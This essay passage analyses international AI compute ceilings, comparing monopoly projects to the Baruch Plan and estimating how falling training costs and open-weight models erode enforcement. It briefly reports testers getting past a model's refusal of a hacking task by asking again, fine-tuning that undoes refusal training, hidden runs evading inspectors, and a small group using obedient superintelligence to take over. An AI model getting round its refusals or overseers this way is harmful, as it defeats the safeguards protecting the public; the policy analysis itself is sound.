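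Intelsat for AGI only partly limits American power. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, need the support of two-thirds of the nine founders, so the United States would need five allies. But enforcement is also a major decision, and the other shareholders together have only 48% of the shares, so they could never outvote the United States to punish an American violation.

The founders' vote is also essential. Companies can buy some of the 23% of shares on sale but can't vote. If they bought all 23% and their shares weren't counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds. The plan's draft treaty leaves out the founders' vote, perhaps by mistake.

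Forethought does not include China as a founder because it assumes that the United States would refuse. It also leaves out Taiwan, to make it easier for China to join later. A project run equally by the United States and China would probably need a consensus rule, which would let each country block penalties for its own violations, as in Scher and colleagues' treaty.

### The plan to internationalize atomic energy

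In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations control the world's uranium and thorium. The Authority would run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made material for bombs. It would also study atomic explosives so that it would be the first to learn of new dangers.

Countries could still do research and run power reactors under license. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel that supposedly could not be used in a bomb. But *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that denaturing fuel is not technically possible. The consultants' line between safe and dangerous activities was therefore much less secure than they thought. A treaty that let outsiders keep large data centers to run AI models would have a similar weakness, since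 the same chips can also train models.

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the countries that hosted them. The consultants wanted to spread the plants around the world, so that a country that seized those on its territory would face rivals with plants of their own. They estimated that such a country would need at least a year to make enough bombs to affect a war.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. Under his version, the Soviet Union and the other great powers could no longer use their Security Council vetoes to block the punishment of violators (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*). His version also left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

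The order of the steps was at least as important. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory to a resource survey at the start. The United States would destroy its bombs only once the Authority could ensure that no other country could build one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could abandon the process partway through after giving up very little. The original report had offered Americans a similar reassurance.

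Baruch presented the plan on June 14, 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then set up a system of control. Moscow also insisted on keeping its veto. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) stresses that the Authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States could count on the majority.

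The Soviet Union was also building its own bomb. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed it in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its first bomb in August 1949. The talks ended that November.

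Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had several separate reasons to fail, including deep mistrust and conflicts of interest around the world. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The history supports this, but partial enforcement still allowed an arms race, and the two superpowers had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

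An AI project would revive the argument about who goes first. If the United States handed over its best models before China opened its data centers, it could not take them back. If China opened its data centers first, it would have to trust the United States not to keep secret copies of its models.

### Who limits the project?

A ban on other developers does not limit the project itself. Forethought's plan would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen and would eventually build superintelligence. Forethought accepts that AGI might arrive sooner in return for more control over when development stops and starts. MAGIC would be more cautious, but it would also build more capable systems as it gained confidence in their safety. Neither project would have a fixed ceiling unless its members added one.

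*Taking control* (2023) argues that a global compute cap would let MAGIC do its research without a race. This is probably the best argument for a monopoly, because a project with no competitors could stop for a year without losing its lead. But the argument holds only if the competitors have stopped. Forethought acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

The project would also need people with the power to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests safeguards for a US government project that an international project could also adopt. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to block new training runs, and both staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modeled on CRITIC, a US intelligence system. In its first year, CRITIC cut the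 time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

These are sensible safeguards, but they all depend on the project's staff and the governments that own it. If those governments agreed to break the ceiling, no outside developer would have a comparable model to check their claims against. They could also break it quickly, since a project with a quarter of the 20 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count could reach 10^27 FLOP in about six days at 40% of peak speed.

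### A prize for thieves and governments

Putting the best models and researchers in one project would also make it the obvious target for spies. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from 1942 to 1946, although it employed about 130,000 people at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb's design.

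MAGIC would vet its staff, monitor their private lives and divide them into separate teams. People who leaked secrets could go to prison. These measures might well protect the models better than companies do now. But members' researchers would see little of each other's work, and that access was supposed to help them catch violations. Secrecy could also slow safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise, though it would be somewhat less secure.

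A government that seized an AI data center and captured usable weights would have the finished model at once. Other countries would not get the year of warning that the 1946 consultants were counting on if a government seized a uranium plant. Under Forethought's plan, nobody could decrypt the weights without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. But a model has to be decrypted to run, so the host country might still be able to copy it unless the chips themselves could protect the decrypted weights.

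The leaders of the founding countries would also have access to kill switches, in case the United States took over the data centers. The switches could stop the chips there, but could not stop someone from running model weights already copied to a computer elsewhere. Their use would need careful rules, because if any one of nine governments could shut everything down, each could threaten to do so whenever it lost a vote.

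Even without a theft or a coup, the project would give its leaders enormous power. The AI Futures Project warns that if companies make superintelligence obedient, a tiny group could control all of it and effectively take over the world. A ceiling would reduce this danger, but the only legal owner of frontier AI would still have a large military and economic advantage.

Forethought proposes sharing control among democracies. Each country would fear domination by the others, so it would insist on checks and balances, including a rule against AI that is loyal to one country or person. That is a good reason to prefer a coalition to a project run by one government, but it is less reassuring when one member has 52% of the shares and half the computing power.

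### Programs outside the project

A monopoly would not eliminate secret programs. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report expected that a secret effort covering every step from the mine to the bomb would be too large to hide. But a secret AI program wouldn't have to make its own chips, because companies have already sold millions of suitable ones. Inspectors would still have to find the missing chips, though they could interpret a discovery more easily, since a large training run outside the project would have no innocent explanation.

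Intelsat is a poor guide to stopping such programs. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, but it did not have to prevent every rival from launching a satellite. The Soviet Union set up its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik stayed small and did Intelsat little harm, whereas even a small AI project above the ceiling could defeat the purpose of the treaty.

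Forethought proposes giving countries outside the project a reason to comply. Those that stayed below the limit would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, while those that exceeded it would lose all AI-related trade. These incentives might persuade a middle-sized country that could not compete anyway, but a great power might not trust a promise about its sovereignty from the only countries allowed to build frontier AI.

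### Several projects under mutual inspection

The AI Futures Project's Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach, with dozens of companies at the frontier under mutual inspection. If one developer behaved recklessly, others would have the knowledge and the models to notice, and no single organization would control all the best AI. But inspectors would have to check many legal training runs.

More projects also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each of $k$ projects has an independent probability $p$ of breaking the ceiling in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

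$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Five projects with a 2% annual risk each have a combined risk of 9.6% a year. A single project would be safer unless its own risk were nearly five times as high as each of theirs. That could happen if it had weak oversight and no competent outsiders to point out its mistakes, but a well-run monopoly has a safety advantage.

Several projects would still be easier for the United States and China to accept, because neither would have to give its best models to an organization that the other might come to control. But each would keep its own laboratories and could start racing again as soon as the agreement broke down.

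## Falling training costs and the lifetime of a cap

Inspectors can enforce a ceiling only while a forbidden training run needs more chips than anyone can hide, whether one project trains frontier models or dozens do. The number of chips needed keeps falling, so a cap that works well in 2027 may be useless in 2032 even if nobody has broken it.

Training gets cheaper for several reasons, and they affect a ceiling differently. Better algorithms and training data reduce the FLOP that a given ability requires. Better chips reduce the price of each FLOP but not the number required. With distillation, a developer avoids much of the work by training a model to imitate a stronger one.

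### Better algorithms and data

The best-known estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, is that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance fell by about a factor of three each year between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of two to six from a 2024 study, and *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses three. But Ho and colleagues' estimate covers only pre-training, and its data end before reasoning models appeared.

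Later estimates are mostly higher. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a factor of six a year, with a range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and tracks how quickly the record for the least compute used to reach each level of ability fell. The median was a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgment was 60. The post forecasts 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's lead author, guessed about 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

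All of these numbers are uncertain. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so a few unusual models can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with about a fifth of the compute, which naively works out to a 244-million-fold improvement per year. Some estimates are much lower. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of about 1.6 a year when data and model size stay fixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

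MIRI's high figures for how fast training costs fall describe the cost of matching abilities that some model already has. They therefore suit Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 FLOP, which existing models already exceed. They probably overstate how fast the cost of a model with unprecedented abilities falls, because nobody can yet copy its methods or train on its outputs.

### Do the gains depend on scale?

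In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the improvement came from. They swapped the newer components of a small modern transformer for older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. The changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimate that other innovations added less than another tenfold. Together, that is less than a 100-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, a period for which Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold. A 100-fold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year.

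The team then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to the much larger runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and a later correction to the balance between model size and data. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions may have come from a couple of old ideas whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips.

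A cap would last longer if algorithmic gains depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown, and a cap stops that growth. A covert program with few chips would also benefit least from methods that need scale.

But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusion depends on extrapolating them by five orders of magnitude. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. If a cap stopped developers from training larger models, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at the permitted size.

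### Cheaper and more efficient chips

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, report that the speed of AI chips grows by a factor of 1.28 to 1.38 a year, depending on the number format. The energy efficiency of the leading AI supercomputers improves by a factor of 1.34 a year, and compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.37 a year.

None of this changes how many FLOP a run needs, but it changes who can pay for it. Suppose a run of 10^24 FLOP costs a million dollars today. If algorithms improve threefold a year and compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, reaching the same ability in five years would cost about $850. If a strict treaty slowed those factors to 1.5 and 1.06, as Parshall assumes, following Rahman, it would cost about $100,000. With Ho's tenfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress and today's hardware trend, it would cost about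 $2, which suggests that such fast progress can't last.

### Distillation

Distillation is better understood as a sudden drop in training compute than as a yearly rate of decline. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger BERT model's ability with 3% of its training compute. The same saving would cut a run that needed 100,000 chips to 3,000.

While the ceiling holds, no model above it is available to copy, so distillation can bring a violator up to the ceiling but probably not far past it. Once one project exceeds the ceiling, others with access to its model could do the same much more cheaply.

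Distillation also complicates the estimates above, because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model, not the larger one it learned from. Gains from copying can therefore look like better algorithms. Some researchers have tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

### How long a measure lasts

Suppose a forbidden run needs $N$ H100-equivalents today and that this number falls by a factor of $g$ each year. After $t$ years the run needs $N/g^t$. An enforcement measure fails when this drops to $M$, the smallest facility that the measure can control. Setting $N/g^T = M$ and solving for $T$ gives the measure's lifetime:

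$$T = \frac{\ln(N/M)}{\ln g}$$

The table shows how long two measures would last against a training run that initially needs 100,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite searches start to fail when the run needs only about 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues' rule on declaring clusters fails when it needs only 16, because a forbidden run would then fit in a cluster that nobody has to declare.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Satellite search | 16-chip rule |
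|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Assumed for a strict treaty | 5.7 years | 21.6 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 8 years |
| 10× | Ho, February 2026 | 1 year | 3.8 years |
| 20× | MIRI, December 2025 | 9 months | 2.9 years |

A cap's lifetime grows only logarithmically as detection improves. If training costs fall by a factor of 3 each year, satellites that could find sites of 1,000 chips instead of 10,000 would make a cap last 2.1 years longer. If costs fell by a factor of only 1.5 each year, every cap would last 2.7 times as long.

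### What the formula leaves out

A patient violator needs fewer chips. The 100,000 in the table is roughly what it takes to reach 10^27 FLOP in ten months, but someone could train for longer. There is a limit to this, because a very long run gets overtaken by a later one that starts with better chips and methods. Parshall puts the longest worthwhile run, in years, at

$$T_{\max} = \frac{1}{h + a + s}$$

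Here $h$, $a$ and $s$ are the annual growth rates of compute per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. The limit is about four and a half months at today's rates and about two years under a strict treaty. A two-year run needs only about 40,000 chips to reach 10^27 FLOP. With runs that long, the lifetime of satellite search at $g = 1.5$ falls from 5.7 years to 3.4, so slowing progress also makes it more worthwhile to cheat with a long run.

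More efficient chips can raise $M$. A site's visibility from space depends on its power use, not on its number of chips. If energy efficiency kept improving by a factor of 1.34 a year, a site that used as much power as 10,000 H100s do today could house 43,000 H100-equivalents in five years. Adding this improvement to the formula cuts the original 5.7 years to 3.3 and the 2.1 years to 1.7.

A violator can also split a run among sites that are each smaller than $M$. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research showing that developers can distribute large runs with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, and warns that large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. Limiting the memory of undeclared clusters would make splitting a run harder, since each site has to hold a copy of the model. Parshall estimates that under Scher and colleagues'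 memory limit, a violator would need about 33,800 sites of 16 chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP, compared with 1,313 if memory were unlimited.

The largest unknown is $N$, the amount of compute needed to train a system above the ceiling. A new training method could suddenly reduce it. If $N$ is already as low as 10,000 chips, the useful lifetime of satellite search is over.

### Training on a desktop

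In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects compute-based rules to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Nvidia already sells a desktop workstation, the DGX Station, whose one GB300 chip has the computing power of a little over two H100s. A training run that needs 100,000 H100s today would fit on that machine in about ten years if the compute required falls threefold a year, in about 27 years if it falls by a factor of 1.5 a year, and in less than five years at Ho's rate.

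Memory might delay this, because the weights of the best downloadable models take up around a terabyte, far more than a gaming card can hold, and training needs additional memory. But governments would have very little warning and few tools if it happened. Registries and inspections of AI chips wouldn't cover hundreds of millions of ordinary computers, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis.

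### More developers above a fixed line

Compute thresholds also become harder to administer as more developers reach them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models (roughly, those that are highly cited, widely used or state of the art) trained with more than 10^26 FLOP:

| Scenario | Start of 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
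| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass that line was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. The projection is hard to check against models built since, because many companies don't report training compute. Of 70 notable base models released in 2023, Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44. In at least one departure from the trend, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and put more effort into post-training, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. If other companies did the same, fewer models would pass 10^26 FLOP than projected, but the models would not necessarily be less capable.

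These are counts of models, and one company can train several. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run grows much more slowly, to 11 a year by 2030 in the median scenario. A regulator that only wanted to watch the leaders could keep raising its threshold, but one enforcing a capability ceiling can't, because a model that was too dangerous in 2026 is still too dangerous when 200 developers can afford to train it.

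Secrecy may slow the spread. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies can keep some of their methods to themselves, which would leave others further behind. But the others still catch up eventually unless shared progress stops completely.

### Lowering the cap

The simplest remedy is to lower the cap as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to drop to 10^24 in a little over six years to keep ability constant. If it falls tenfold a year, the cap would have to drop that far in three years.

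Lowering the cap works fairly well in declared data centers, where inspectors can apply the new limit, but it does much less about hidden ones. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors have about five years to find 16 hidden H100s. To have the same five years with a cap of 10^22 FLOP, they would have to be able to find less than a fifth of one H100. Each reduction would also ban more harmless work, and regulators would have to impose it before anyone had shown that the old cap was too high.

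### Making fewer chips

Governments could also slow or stop the production of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete halt feasible because so few plants and suppliers are involved. Stopping production at the packaging stage would largely spare phones and other products whose chips are made in the same logic plants.

A halt would keep the stock of chips from growing and make the remaining ones more expensive. It might also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. At the rates Parshall uses for a strict treaty, with spending growing by 3% a year, the effective size of the largest affordable run would grow about 1.6-fold a year, compared with about 14-fold at today's rates. The slower rates are assumptions, since nobody has tried such a treaty.

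But a halt does nothing about chips already hidden. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a million hidden chips could, after three years, do the work of 27 million chips running today's algorithms. A complete halt would also be a serious loss to the public, because AI services could grow only as fast as existing chips became more productive.

### Restricting research

Because algorithms are changing faster than any other part of the problem, Scher and colleagues propose restricting research that advances general AI capabilities or would undermine verification. Barnett, who also worked on that proposal, thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. Algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, because governments can't confiscate a published method the way they can confiscate chips. Companies and smaller groups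 continue to publish work on distributed training, which would make a future ceiling harder to enforce.

The case for a research ban is strong if the ceiling has to last for decades, but a ban would intrude on ordinary scientific work more than any other remedy. A method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. Alignment research, which the ceiling is supposed to protect, often involves new ways to train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, grew partly out of safety research and also made chatbots much more useful. Officials would have to decide which experiments to allow, and researchers would have good reason to fear bad decisions.

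Policing research is much harder than counting chips. Barnett warns that researchers could escape regular interviews by moving to countries that refuse to cooperate. A state might also keep inspectors out of classified research even if it were complying with the rules. But other governments might notice if many of the best researchers disappeared into a secret program.

How broad a ban on algorithm research needs to be depends partly on whether new ideas must be tested at large scale, which is disputed. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. If most important ideas need a large test, inspectors who control the big clusters already control much of the research, and governments could use a narrower ban. If better data drives most progress, a ban on algorithm research would not cover it. Companies that prepare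 training data now earn over a billion dollars a year, and much of what they do looks like ordinary editing, grading and software work.

### When AI systems do the research

A ban that relies on interviewing people would be far less effective if AI systems did the research. Inspectors would then have to examine what the models in declared data centers were working on, and a small hidden cluster could run its own team of AI researchers.

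AI is already speeding up this work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling about every month. METR, an independent evaluator, studied Anthropic from the inside from August to October 2026. According to Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI. The AI mostly helped human researchers and did not yet make major contributions to training on its own. If algorithmic efficiency also improved twice as fast, a threefold yearly fall would become ninefold and every lifetime in the table would halve.

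Progress could also keep accelerating without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the productivity gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9%, though it seems to be rising.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a less reassuring result with a different model. AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks, and it also has to do more research with each unit of compute. Improving only one of these isn't enough:

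$$\min(r_C, r_E) > 1$$

Here $r_E$ is the number of times the effective supply of AI research labor doubles when total past research effort doubles. The other return, $r_C$, measures in the same way how quickly AI removes the limit set by tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli estimates $r_E$ at 1.07 and $r_C$ at 3.45, with wide uncertainty. Progress accelerates in 49% of the simulations.

The rate at which algorithms become more efficient accounts for more of that uncertainty than all other factors combined. Progress never took off in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew most slowly, but it took off in 85% of the fifth where efficiency grew fastest. The same rate determines how long a compute cap lasts, so it may also determine whether AI research can take off under the cap. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which would be severe under a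 strict treaty, so 49% is probably too high for that case.

This is a strong argument for setting the ceiling below the point where AI can automate AI research, as Scher and colleagues propose. Plan A would go past that point and allow huge numbers of expert-level AIs to work in guarded data centers. Its inspectors would have to make sure those AIs worked on alignment and not on cheaper ways to train their successors, even though the same experiment can serve both purposes.

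## Open-weight models just below the ceiling

Under most of the proposed ceilings, a company could publish the weights of any model below the limit. Today's open-weight models are already very capable. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and anyone can download all 2.8 trillion parameters from the company's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the sharing site Hugging Face.

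A company that runs a model only on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights gives up these options permanently. Nobody can find every copy, and the developer can't see what people do with a copy on a private machine. Users can also often undo refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. AISI's testers didn't need to do this when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, because asking again a few times was enough.

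Published weights also give a violator a large head start. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which it published in January 2026. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about 29 years to do that much training. Someone who downloads the weights can skip that training and use the chips to improve the model.

### From a legal model to a forbidden one

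The argument for stricter rules on open models goes like this:

1. A developer legally trains a model just below the ceiling and publishes it.
2. Other people make it more capable with further training, better tools or longer reasoning.
3. This costs far less than training from scratch, so many people can do it and inspectors will miss some of them.
4. Some copies end up above the ceiling, even though the original model complied with it.

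If $A$ is the model's ability at release, $g$ is the most that anyone can add later, and $L$ is the ceiling, a regulator should allow publication only if

$$A + g \le L$$

A closed model needs a margin too, but its developer can withdraw it if someone discovers a way to push it past the ceiling. For an open model, $g$ has to cover every method anyone invents for as long as copies exist.

### How soon open models would reach the line

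The first step depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Researchers usually measure this gap by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing center, has done this for several Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026) and, earlier, DeepSeek V4 (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure, and *Open-weight models* gives Epoch AI's estimate for hacking.

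| Source | Open model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3, 2026 | General | 3 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

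Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't train for. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models in hacking, so the gap may be shrinking. But its researchers don't claim to know whether open models will match the jump that the best closed models made in April 2026. In July, a joint British and American test (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models.

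A ceiling would probably eliminate the gap between closed and open-weight models. Closed developers would have to stop at the ceiling while open-weight developers kept advancing, and at the rates in the table, open-weight models would reach it within about a year. Any rule for models just below the ceiling would therefore matter almost from the start.

### Gains after release

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good test of the second step because Moonshot AI made it by further post-training Kimi K3, whose weights were already due for release by July 27. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work. The score on the company's own test of long coding projects rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

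Raschka's combined index suggests a larger improvement. K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4. If K3's weights came out on schedule, K3 matched the frontier of late April, and K3.1 Pro matched that of about September 1. Post-training alone therefore produced a gain equal to roughly four months of frontier progress.

DeepSeek's models give a rough idea of how much compute it takes to improve an existing model. The company built both R1 (the May 2025 version) and V3.2 (December 2025) on its V3 base model. Epoch AI estimates that V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, 5% more than R1's 4.0 × 10^24. V3.2 scores about 4 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or around two months of progress if 8 points correspond to four months. The error ranges of the two scores overlap, so this is weak evidence. But it illustrates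 why $g$ is hard to bound, since DeepSeek improved an old base model with methods it didn't have when it trained that model.

Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow 10^23 FLOP of post-training on an existing model. That is less than 2% of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, and 16 H100s could perform it in six months, assuming they had enough memory.

Longer reasoning can improve a model's performance without extra training. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When testers re-ran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. At the reported doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. Part of the gain may be luck, because the model got a second try only at tasks it had failed. GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model,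 but anyone running an open one can choose the token budget, and tokens are cheap. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated company network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Better specialists or a higher general level?

Training for familiar tests can apparently raise a model's score much more than its general ability. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI then gave it a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, where GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 61% and GPT-5.5 78%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 scored about the same on GPQA Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science.

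A small group that fine-tunes an open model will therefore probably improve it at specific tasks rather than in general. This could push the model past a ceiling on one dangerous skill, such as hacking, but is less likely to push it past a ceiling on general ability. Moonshot reported gains in every domain for K3.1 Pro, but it is a large developer with specialized infrastructure, and under a ceiling its chips would be in declared facilities. So the third step of the argument is weaker than it looks, because cheap improvements tend to be narrow.

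Longer reasoning is the main exception. It takes few resources and helps with many kinds of difficult problems, so a model released just below a general ceiling could plausibly exceed it with enough tokens.

### The case for openness

Some safety research, including work by AISI's Model Transparency team, requires access to a model's weights. Outsiders can study an open model without asking its developer, and they can repeat a test years later because nobody can change or retire the model they tested. Companies and hospitals can run open models without sending their data to anyone.

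Open models also limit the power of a few companies. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, who accuses the leading closed companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open competition. A source close to the administration told Axios that those companies or their allies propose a ban every three to five months. A ceiling would make concentrated power a greater worry, because a handful of licensed companies might hold the best legal AI for decades.

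Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of what people do with open models. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers diagnose cassava disease on phones with no signal. Mozilla campaigns for openness, but these benefits are real. They don't depend on frontier ability, so a rule that applied only near the ceiling wouldn't affect them. Such a rule is harder to reconcile with the argument that open models promote competition, because open models well below the ceiling may not put much pressure on the companies at the ceiling.

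China's lead in open models complicates any restriction by the United States alone. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, were open in August 2026, and that Chinese companies built seven of them. An American ban would remove Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, but would leave available China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months ahead by Raschka's measure.

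### Rules for release

The simplest response is to set a lower limit for open-weight models. If people can add about 8 points on Epoch AI's index after release, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the limit for publication should be at least 8 points below the ceiling. Developers could keep publishing useful models, but regulators would have to guess how much future methods will add. If they guessed too low, they could lower the limit, but that wouldn't affect models already released.

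A year's delay would let regulators see what customers and researchers achieve with the closed version before deciding whether to allow publication of the weights. AISI values the present gap because it gives defenders time to fix their systems before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. That time is already useful. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 for each of six releases. But delay doesn't make a model less capable, so it can support a ceiling only if regulators are willing to refuse publication at the end. Moonshot waited about twelve days after launching K3.1 Pro to release the weights.

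A complete ban on publication near the ceiling is easier to apply, since officials don't have to estimate $g$ precisely. It would still need China's agreement, and it wouldn't prevent theft or leaks.

Developers could also try to make weights resist modification. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues trained models to keep their safeguards through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, but Qi and colleagues soon found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat such protections. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left out texts about biological threats, and their small models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such texts. The models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt.

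Moonshot tried something similar on a large model, cutting hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This may reduce one kind of misuse, but it does little to enforce a general ceiling. A developer can remove facts about pathogens and still have a useful model, but few customers would want a model that can't plan, program or reason.

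### Policy in the United States, Europe and China

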